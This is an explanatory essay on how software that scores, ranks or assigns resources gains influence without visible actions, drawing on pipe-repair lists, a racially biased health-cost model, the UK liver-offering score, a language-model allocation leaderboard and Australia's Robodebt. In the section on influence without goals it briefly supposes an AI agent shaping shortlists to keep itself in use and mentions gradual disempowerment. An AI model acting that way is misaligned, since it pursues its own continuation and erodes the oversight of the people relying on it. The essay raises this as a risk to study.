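# How AI that allocates resources and people accumulates influence without taking visible actions

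## Allocation systems and the influence at issue

An allocation system is software that scores, ranks, matches or schedules people, money or work when there is not enough to meet every demand. Governments and companies use these systems to choose which suppliers a buyer considers, which bridges an inspector visits, which benefit claims an official investigates and which employees work on Saturday. Staff then do the visible work, and a manager may usually overrule the software, but it may still determine much of the outcome. People who supervise AI mostly monitor actions such as sending messages and changing files, and a system that produces a ranked list takes few such actions.

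A hypothetical water company has 40,000 sections of pipe and enough crews to replace 200 of them this year. Each January, a program scores every section and ranks them from highest to lowest. A manager reads the top of the list, perhaps swaps a few jobs because a road is already closed, and signs it. An observer would see a manager approving and crews digging. But the program had already excluded nearly all of the other 39,800 sections before the manager saw the list, without anyone looking at them or deciding to refuse them.

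The ranking also depends on the formula. Suppose a pipe under a hospital has a 2% chance of bursting this year and would do £500,000 of damage, while a pipe under a housing estate has a 10% chance and would do £60,000. If the program multiplies chance by damage, the hospital pipe comes first, with an expected loss of £10,000 against £6,000. If it ranks by chance alone, the estate pipe comes first. Someone chose between those formulas, possibly years ago and possibly at a software firm in another country, and nobody asks the manager who signs the list which one to use.

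### The steps and the settings

Allocation systems differ a great deal in what they hand out, but they run through roughly the same steps.

1. Data come in: pipe ages and past bursts for the water company, income records and application forms for a benefits office.
2. The software scores each case. The score usually rests on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the organisation cares about. Past repairs, for example, stand in for the condition of a pipe that nobody has dug up.
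3. The software ranks the cases by score, or matches them, as when it pairs nurses with shifts.
4. The software applies a cut-off, the score above which a case receives the resource. The amount available usually fixes it: with money for 200 pipes, the cut-off is whatever the 200th pipe scored.
5. People carry out the result. At this point an official may override the system, which means replacing its output with a human decision in a particular case.
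6. The organisation records what happened, and the records often join the next round's data.

The people with formal authority, meaning the legal or organisational right to decide, mostly act at step 5. The people who shape the earlier steps, by buying the software, choosing its formula and setting the budget, are often different, and they make their choices before anyone knows which cases will gain or lose. Step 6 can close a feedback loop, in which past allocations produce the data that guide later ones. For example, a company that digs only at the pipes ranked high on its list will learn mostly about those pipes.

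Most of the evidence comes from four settings. In procurement, software scores suppliers or their bids, and a buyer chooses from the resulting shortlist. In maintenance and inspection, it ranks pipes, bridges or restaurants by estimated risk, and crews and inspectors work down the list. In welfare, it helps determine who qualifies, how much support a person gets and whose claim an investigator examines. In staff assignment, it assigns shifts, patients or delivery jobs, which indirectly determines what people earn and what experience they gain.

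### Four kinds of software

The software itself comes in four kinds, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

The simplest allocation system is a fixed rule that a person wrote in code, such as "refuse the claim if savings exceed the limit". Many of the best-documented failures, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, involved fixed rules and no AI. Developers train a predictive model on past cases, and it produces an estimate for each new one, such as the chance that a pipe will burst. The training procedure finds the rule that connects soil type to bursts in the data, so no one writes it.

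An optimiser searches for the combination of assignments that maximises or minimises a quantity its builders chose, called the objective, within stated limits. For a staff roster, let x(i,j) equal 1 if worker i gets shift j and 0 if not, and let c(i,j) be the cost of that pairing. The optimiser then minimises the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j) over all pairs, while giving every shift exactly one worker and no worker more than five shifts. Because it decides all the assignments together, whether one nurse gets Saturday off depends on everybody else's contracts and availability, so the nurse may have no individual score to dispute.

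A language-model agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a task, with a model trained on text choosing each step. If asked to find five suitable suppliers, it might search the web, read company accounts, discard dozens of candidates and write up the rest. Its criteria may exist only in a short instruction and in what the model learned in training.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in a similar way, into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. The glass-box and black-box classes separate trained models by whether a person can follow their workings. Optimisers have no class of their own. The paper puts two systems in different classes if the difference between them changes what officials or citizens can do, such as whether an auditor can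 inspect the logic or an applicant can contest the result, but not merely because one is more accurate.

They also argue that fixed rules matter in a discussion of AI, because hand-coded systems already move discretion away from the official who meets the applicant and into the design of the software. Even a readable rule can have unpredictable effects. In their example, a rule that declines benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may shut out women who took maternity leave. Thousands of such rules can interact in ways that no one person can keep track of.

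The same paper, however, gives reason for care in applying findings about one kind of system to another. In a sample of recent, highly cited research on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% of papers used one kind of system to motivate their work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Evidence about a fixed rule can reasonably be applied to a language-model agent when it concerns something both involve, such as a cut-off or a hurried official, but it applies poorly when it depends on someone being able to read the rule.

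### Influence, authority and power

Writers on AI often use "influence" and "power" as if they meant the same thing. *Decisions and Nondecisions*, by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1963), criticized studies of local politics for the same confusion and defined the terms. By their definition, A has power over B when they want different things and B gives way for fear of losing something that matters more to him. Their example is an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man stops because of the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the relation is one of authority. If he charges the gate and the sentry shoots him, the threat has failed and the sentry has used force. Influence differs from power in that it involves no threat of a penalty.

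By these definitions, a repair list has no power over the manager who signs it. The manager may follow it out of trust, which is close to authority, or because there is no time to check it, which is influence. If head office penalises managers who depart from the list, it is head office that has power over them. A household whose pipe ranks 900th isn't complying with anything and has no opportunity to refuse. Bachrach and Baratz treat that absence of choice as a mark of force.

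A narrower idea is more useful for measuring what an allocation system does. Allocation-based influence is the difference a system makes to who gets what, through rankings and assignments rather than separate visible acts. Measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system. If engineers working without the program would have picked 150 of the same 200 pipes, the program changed 50 places, or a quarter of the year's work. If they would have picked all 200, it had no influence in this sense, even if the crews followed its list exactly. The size of the influence doesn't measure its merit, since the 50 new pipes may be better choices than the ones they replaced. In either case the manager keeps formal authority over the whole list, but real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, can shift elsewhere.

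*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that power has a second face, the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision at all. Many researchers at the time looked for power by asking who prevailed when a community made contested decisions, but a group that can keep an issue off the agenda never has to win a vote on it. The paper called this practice nondecision-making and described it as limiting the scope of actual decision-making to "safe" issues. A supplier shortlist has a similar effect on a small scale, because the buyer chooses freely among the five firms listed and does not consider a sixth that was left off.

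The parallel is limited because Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people who shape a community's values and procedures to favour some interests over others, whereas a pipe can rank 900th without anyone intending it. A company that can replace only 200 pipes must also leave most of them alone, with or without software. But a researcher who studies only the decisions people made will still miss the choices that never reached them, as Bachrach and Baratz argued.

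### Influence without goals

A program that sorts pipes can change which streets get new pipes, even though it has no desires. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go much further in *The Digital Gorilla*, arguing that certain advanced AI systems have become de facto centres of power and that law should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They call this a "functional, not ontological, claim" because it rests on what the systems do, including how they constrain choices and distribute resources, and requires no view about consciousness or personhood. The functional part seems right, and an account of allocation needs nothing more. The word "actor" is more doubtful when the system is a ranking program, because it draws attention away from whoever picked the formula. Such a program also lacks power under Bachrach and Baratz's stricter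 definition, since it has no values that could conflict with anyone's and makes no threats.

If influence does not require goals, there are three separate reasons to worry about it. The first is a badly chosen objective. A water company that minimises reported bursts will neglect districts where residents rarely phone in, even though nobody at the company wishes them harm. The second is a person who controls the system. Anyone who can edit the weights in a supplier score can steer contracts to a friend, and the resulting list will look as impersonal as before. The third is an AI with aims of its own, such as an agent that compiles shortlists so as to keep itself in use. A fixed rule cannot have such aims, but it is much less clear whether language-model agents can, or whether they would pursue them through allocation. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over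 society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, does not depend on AI having such aims.

The three call for different remedies: a better objective, tighter control over who can change the settings, or limits on what the AI may decide. The output alone may not show which one applies. If a street climbs 150 places between one year's list and the next, the cause could be a deteriorating pipe, a flawed proxy, a favour to a councillor or something the model itself was pursuing.

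### How common such systems are

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has an official count of allocation systems. The nearest American figure comes from the federal government's inventory of its own AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, published on 14 April 2026. The inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

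Sources differ on the rate of growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, counts 41 agencies and gives an increase of 69%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the rise reflected fuller reporting and no major change in use.

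Most of these entries are not allocation systems, judging by the categories in the published breakdowns, which don't include allocation. Science is the most common category, followed by administrative functions, IT, law enforcement and health, although agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of uses. Typical tasks are summarising documents and answering staff questions through a chatbot, neither of which allocates anything. Allocation systems are more likely to be found among entries such as the 17 at the Social Security Administration that, by Brookings' count, support service delivery and benefits processing, though some of those will only handle forms.

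Agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12.3%, as "high-impact". An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, puts 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security. The high-impact total is not a count of allocation systems either. A use qualifies if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action, whereas the previous administration's test required only that the output significantly influence the result. Under the newer wording, a repair list that a manager reviews and signs could pass as mere advice and so not qualify.

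Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, thought it would be much easier to establish whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all. Of the uses with the older risk label that Brookings could match across both years, 85% kept a high-impact designation after the change. Agencies downgraded 32, including tools that triage threats at FBI field offices, and cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of them. Disclosure is the larger gap, since more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks.

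The inventory also omits states, cities, private employers, the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form, so a scheduling feature inside a purchased personnel package might never get its own entry. The omission of states matters particularly for welfare. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty government AI projects and found that state governments often combine helpful functions with gatekeeping in welfare administration and public health. Thirty chosen cases cannot show how widespread the pattern is, but they suggest that much of it would not appear in a federal inventory.

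The British government has no comparable total. The technology minister Ian Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament on 24 February that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Murray had answered an earlier question about a register of AI systems by pointing to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The standard's wording suits allocation better than the American test, since a ranking can significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis. The standard is government policy, not law, and officials enforce it through spending controls that require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool.

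Surveys of AI can also miss simple rules-based automation, the oldest kind of allocation system. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, excluded it when asking government bodies about their AI for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The survey would probably have missed a British equivalent of Robodebt.

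## How a score and a cut-off decide who gets what

Most allocation systems score each case and give the K available places to the K cases with the highest scores. Computer scientists call this the top-K rule, and for the water company K is 200. The budget sets the cut-off, so a pipe that qualifies one year can miss out the next if the budget shrinks, even though its score hasn't changed.

Once the scores exist, the rule leaves almost nothing to argue about except how they are produced, which designers usually decide before the first case arrives.

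Suppose six people apply to a care programme with three places. Officials rate each applicant's need out of 10 and convert the applicant's past treatment costs to the same scale. The score is w × need + (1 − w) × cost, where w is the weight given to need, from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks the three highest scores in each column.

| Applicant | Need | Past cost | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 0.65 | Score at w = 0.5 |
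|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6.9* | 6.55* | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 6.5* | 6.25* | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0* | 6.0 | 6.0* |
| D | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.05* | 6.5* |
| E | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 6.0* |
| F | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

A, B and C get the places at w = 0.7, but at w = 0.5 C, D and E get them, and the two neediest applicants get nothing. The software followed the rule both times, so an auditor checking each decision would find no errors. If A appealed, the reviewer would recalculate A's score as 5.5, confirm that three people scored higher, and reject the appeal.

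C's need and cost are equal, so C scores 6.0 at every weight. But C wins at 0.7, loses at 0.65 and wins again at 0.5, because the other applicants' scores change with the weight.

The weight is the most visible of several choices in the formula. Including cost implies an objective, perhaps to save money by reaching expensive patients early. Rating need out of 10 requires a proxy, since nobody can observe need directly. A buyer who scores bids on price and quality makes similar choices.

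Changing a score's objective can matter far more than changing its weights. Nevada used to allocate extra school funding based on family income. It then adopted a commercial system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024) reports that the number of students who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000. Districts cut programmes and budgets. Poor students no longer qualified if the system predicted they would graduate. That was a decision about whom the money is for, although it could easily pass for a technical upgrade.

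### What scarcity does to a ranking

Many agencies sort people into bands instead of giving everyone a separate rank. Moon and Guha (2026) worked out the consequences in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, assuming that people in the same band have an equal chance. Everyone in the bands above the cut-off gets the resource, everyone in the bands below gets nothing, and people in the band where the cut-off falls share what is left. With 100 places, 80 people in the top band and 50 in the next, each person in the second band has a 20-in-50 chance, or 40%. If ten more people enter the top band, that chance drops to 20%, even though the second band hasn't changed.

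Moon and Guha also showed that the relative gap between two groups can grow without limit as places become scarcer. Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 100 places, and 60 go to one group and 40 to the other, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. With only 20 places, the split might be 18 to 2, or 9 to 1, if the first group has more members near the top of the ranking. Yet the difference between the groups' success rates has narrowed from 20 percentage points to 16. An agency can therefore report that a budget cut made its ranking more equal or less equal, depending on whether it uses the difference or the ratio.

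There is still a good mathematical argument for the top-K rule. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the aim is to reach as many people in need as possible, and each score is the person's true probability of being in need, then an agency that makes no further checks can do no better than serve the highest scores first. The agency will still make mistakes. If 100 people each have a 70% chance of being in need and all of them get help, about 30 will not have needed it.

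An agency that can verify some cases in person can reduce those mistakes, and Cortes-Gomez and colleagues showed that it should check the cases around the cut-off. People with the highest scores are worth serving without a check, and those with the lowest rarely turn out to be in need. But this advice depends on the score being accurate. If the proxy is wrong, someone in great need may rank far below the cut-off, where the agency would not check.

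### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The example's use of past cost comes from a real case. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used predictive model and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

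The team had access to the model's inputs, outputs and objective, along with data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

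The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Cost seems a reasonable proxy for health needs, since sicker people generally need more care, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They pointed to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. The score therefore made patients who had received too little care look healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

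To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated the swap until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which isn't available when patients are selected, so the result is more useful for measuring the size of the error than for predicting what a corrected model would achieve.

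In another test, closer to a realistic repair, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3%. Their share was 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat less accurate on cost, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Whoever chose the outcome to predict had nearly as much control over the programme's racial make-up as if they had set it directly.

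The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found the same problem, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal scores. It then worked with the researchers on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This did not require changing the training method or the rest of the data. The result is encouraging, but finding the problem took unusual access.

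### The score for donated livers

Britain's liver-offering scheme has a clearer objective, which makes its difficulties instructive. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that before 2018 livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and need determined which patient came first within each centre. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering most livers from donors with brain-stem death to named patients nationally. For most adults, the order depends on a Transplant Benefit Score, which is calculated from statistical models of survival.

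NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. A working group chose this measure after considering which system would produce the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. In effect, patients compete for each liver and only the top-ranked one is selected (K = 1). A surgeon may decline the liver for the named patient but may not give it to another patient.

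Calculating expected survival requires a time limit. The score uses five years because long-term data were scarce when the scheme began. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups, objects that this limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties.

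The limit can change which patient gets a liver. In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 36 years and the older one 11. If the score counts only the first five years, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older one 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

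The five-year limit probably isn't the whole explanation. The joint response quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score's estimate of transplant benefit rises with age. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the minimum criteria for listing would have scored above many severely ill younger ones. Younger patients also waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info, so some gap existed before the score.

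The scheme has achieved at least part of what its designers wanted, and the patient groups themselves accept that fewer people have died waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives more mixed yearly figures. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died on the list or became too ill to stay on it within a year of joining. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, and one-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. Neither these figures nor the score measures quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who waited two years, described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible.

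Officials have adjusted the score several times, and once changed its results by accident. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected how many liver patients appeared by name on the matching list. Staff removed it after eight days. In October 2022 they updated the estimates behind the score, and in May 2023 they set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero. Each adjustment could reorder patients across the country without anyone making a decision about a particular patient.

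A formal review followed, and patients saw its draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on the draft, supports proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, include quality of life, let patients appeal against their priority, and build a tool that calculates a patient's score. It also complains that officials had gone more than five years without implementing adjustments already agreed. In late 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still helping to evaluate changes arising from the review, and the organisation's web page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still describes the benefit score as the method in use.

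### Language models as allocators

The liver score has written weights that somebody can adjust, but there may be none when a language model divides resources on general instructions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models in this role, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Each model assigned work to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of differing ability. The work was 63 sequences of 50 questions from standard tests of mathematics and fact-finding. The researchers treated each question as a job opportunity, so a recipient that got more questions counted as better off. After each assignment, the allocating model received running scores for efficiency and fairness. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the answers, and longer answers cost more. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient,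 a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. The overall score was fairness multiplied by efficiency.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored highest among the models, at 30.1, and GPT-5-High scored lowest, at 18.0. Two simple rules beat all of them. Giving each question to whoever had received the fewest so far scored 36.5, and choosing among the recipients with the best returns scored 31.2. Random assignment scored 27.6, ahead of 15 of the 20 models.

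That last result is partly due to the formula, which heavily rewards equal shares. On efficiency alone, random assignment did worse than every model. The leaderboard's order therefore depends on what its designers chose to multiply.

The models' rankings are less troubling than how easily instructions changed their allocations. When Shi and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 while its efficiency rose. They also added threats of penalties for inequality, or promises of reward for equal shares, to ten models' instructions. Either approach raised fairness by 0.08 on average and reduced efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Threats had a much larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its fairness by 0.23 and reducing its efficiency by 18 points.

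These changes in wording had much the same effect as changing w for the six applicants, but no new weight would appear in the records. A manager who asks for shorter answers to save money probably doesn't expect to change who gets the work.

Some models also relied too heavily on a proxy. Each recipient began with a public ability rating, and the models that people rank highest in conversation tended to give that rating more weight than the recipient's actual results.

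The recipients were software, the jobs were quiz questions and the models date from 2025, so the experiment can't establish how a current model would divide housing or medical care among people. It does give an organisation a reason to write down the formula and have the model apply it, instead of asking the model for a fair division, which may differ each time.

### Scores compared with human discretion

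These problems don't show that people would do better on their own. A written formula gives identical cases the same score, whoever is on duty. Human arrangements can fall short of that. Under the old liver scheme, a patient's chances depended partly on the zone where the donor died.

Explicit scoring can also be more accurate than human judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients the hospital enrolled, largely on doctors' decisions, with those various rules would have picked. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Choosing the same number at random from patients with the same scores would have captured 3.4%, so the doctors' judgement added nothing on this measure. Ranking patients by predicted cost would have captured 4.7%, and ranking them by predicted illness 7.6%.

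Doctors did no better at correcting the racial bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, a difference well within chance. Ranking patients by predicted illness would have raised the share to 29.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, since the simulations ignored practical obstacles to enrolment, and the sickest patients may not be the ones a programme helps most. Still, a hospital could not have relied on its doctors to fix the faulty score.

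Discretion looks better in the liver scheme. Transplant centres still choose which of their patients receive livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped, and these made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients, because doctors can use it to help people whom the national score disadvantages. It wants centres to keep that freedom until a redesigned score has been shown to work. Unlike the hospital's doctors, the transplant doctors know which patients the score tends to disadvantage and have a separate supply of livers with which to help them.

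Explicit scoring also lets people read the weights and argue about them. Le and Espinoza make this case for fixed rules such as income thresholds, which let the public trace how money moves. They also warn that officials can present cuts as the impartial result of "data-driven" systems, and Nevada's experience suggests that this risk is real. An explicit score can still be only partly visible. The liver score combines 21 facts about the patient with 7 about the donor, and the patient groups say that the weight on each remains unclear. This makes the score hard to dispute, because neither patients nor their doctors can recalculate it.

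Simpler rules are easier to challenge. Britain's separate scheme for hearts put children behind adults in the queue for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and children waited five times as long. A parent could understand this rule from a single sentence and see who was losing by it. Doctors and families objected. On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

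## Robodebt and the automation of welfare decisions

From 2015 to late 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme that used software to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare and to demand the money back. Its main rule was simply to divide a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights of that year. The debt notices didn't explain this rule, so few recipients could see what had gone wrong.

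Robodebt used no AI, but the case is useful for studying allocation because a public inquiry obtained the emails, legal advice and briefing papers behind the system, which outsiders almost never see. The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It concluded that the way officials used income averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with Australia's social security law.

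### Checking 20,000 files a year

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Employers told the Australian Taxation Office what they had paid each worker over the year, and the department looked for people who had declared less than that to Centrelink. It found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, staff reviewed only about 20,000 of them, choosing those with the largest gaps and the highest likelihood of overpayment. This was another use of the top-K rule, with K set by how many cases staff had time to review.

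A compliance officer read each chosen file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment details. The department raised a debt, if at all, only after these steps.

Officials saw the unreviewed discrepancies as uncollected money. In early 2015 they proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. The government expected the package containing this measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the new debts. Compliance officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed 43 years to finish, so the savings depended on doing most of the work without them.

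The estimate was also unsound. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and according to the commission's overview, the files officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

Under the new process, the software compared the two sets of records and the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient didn't reply, or didn't give an explanation that the system accepted, the software automatically averaged the employer's figure across the period and calculated a debt. Officers had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their actual pay.

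### How averaging creates a debt

An example with invented benefit rules shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight to a person with no earnings. Recipients can earn up to $150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area), and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn above that (the taper).

A casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The worker claims benefit only in the fortnights without work, reports everything correctly and owes nothing.

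The tax record contains only the yearly total of $26,000. Averaging divides it by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the worker earned nothing. The taper then cuts each benefit payment by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425, so the system claims back $5,525 over the 13 benefit fortnights. The real scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,077.50.

A worker might earn $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claim benefits in 13 of those fortnights and declare no earnings.

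| | Casual worker | Steady worker |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings in the tax record | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Actual earnings in a benefit fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Correct benefit | $500 | $75 |
| Debt claimed after averaging | $5,525 | $5,525 |
| Debt actually owed | $0 | $5,525 |

Averaging calculates the steady worker's debt correctly but gets the casual worker's entirely wrong. Their tax records are identical, so no formula that uses only those records can distinguish between them. That requires knowing when each of them worked, which a compliance officer used to ask the employer.

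Averaging can also work for some people whose pay varies. Someone on benefit all year who earns $200 one fortnight and $400 the next should lose $25 and then $125 of benefit. Averaging gives earnings of $300 a fortnight and a loss of $75 each time, for the same total of $150. The method fails when earnings fall below the free area or rise high enough to end the benefit (at $1,150 under these rules), because the taper stops applying at those limits. People who move between casual jobs and benefits cross those limits often.

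Australian law based entitlement on what someone actually earned in each fortnight, so that they would get help in the fortnights when they earned little or nothing. In the example, averaging assigns income to the 13 fortnights without pay, which the benefit exists to cover.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, there was no debt unless an officer could establish that someone had been overpaid, but Robodebt let the averaged figure stand unless the recipient disproved it.

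Disproving a debt was often impractical. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) write in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, and that for many people the debts were effectively impossible to contest.

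Many recipients didn't know there was anything to contest. The department wrote to the postal address or online account it had on file, which a person who had left benefits years before might no longer use. In pilots during 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Officials could therefore have expected that most cases would be decided using the averaged figure because the recipient hadn't replied.

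Replying to the letter could produce the same result. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned in the period. The casual worker in the example could truthfully confirm $26,000, and the software would average it and raise the debt. The commission's overview found that people received no warning of this. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people had averaged debts, or 76% of those who had gone through the online version.

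The department designed the letters to keep its staff out of the process. Employees who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" left out the compliance division's telephone number so that recipients would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

This removed staff from the step where they would have noticed the error. An officer who rang the casual worker's employer would have learned that the job covered only half the year. Murray and colleagues quote the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. The department later had to take on many temporary staff to handle enquiries, so the scheme moved much of the human work to after the debt notice had gone out, when the recipient already had a debt to disprove.

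The secretary of the department kept the formal authority to decide whether a debt existed, but in practice, authority over most cases had passed to whoever decided what would happen when a recipient didn't answer.

### Four years of legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

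By 3 March a draft of the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

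In September 2016 the department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Within about three months newspapers were carrying many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. Reports also linked the scheme to a young man's suicide. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining that averaging was producing inaccurate results.

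The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its lawyers that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or case law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

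The Ombudsman's wording shows how a faulty system can pass a check. The casual worker's $5,525 is also accurate based on the available information, if that information is one yearly total. An inspector can confirm that the software follows its rules without asking whether those rules can establish a debt.

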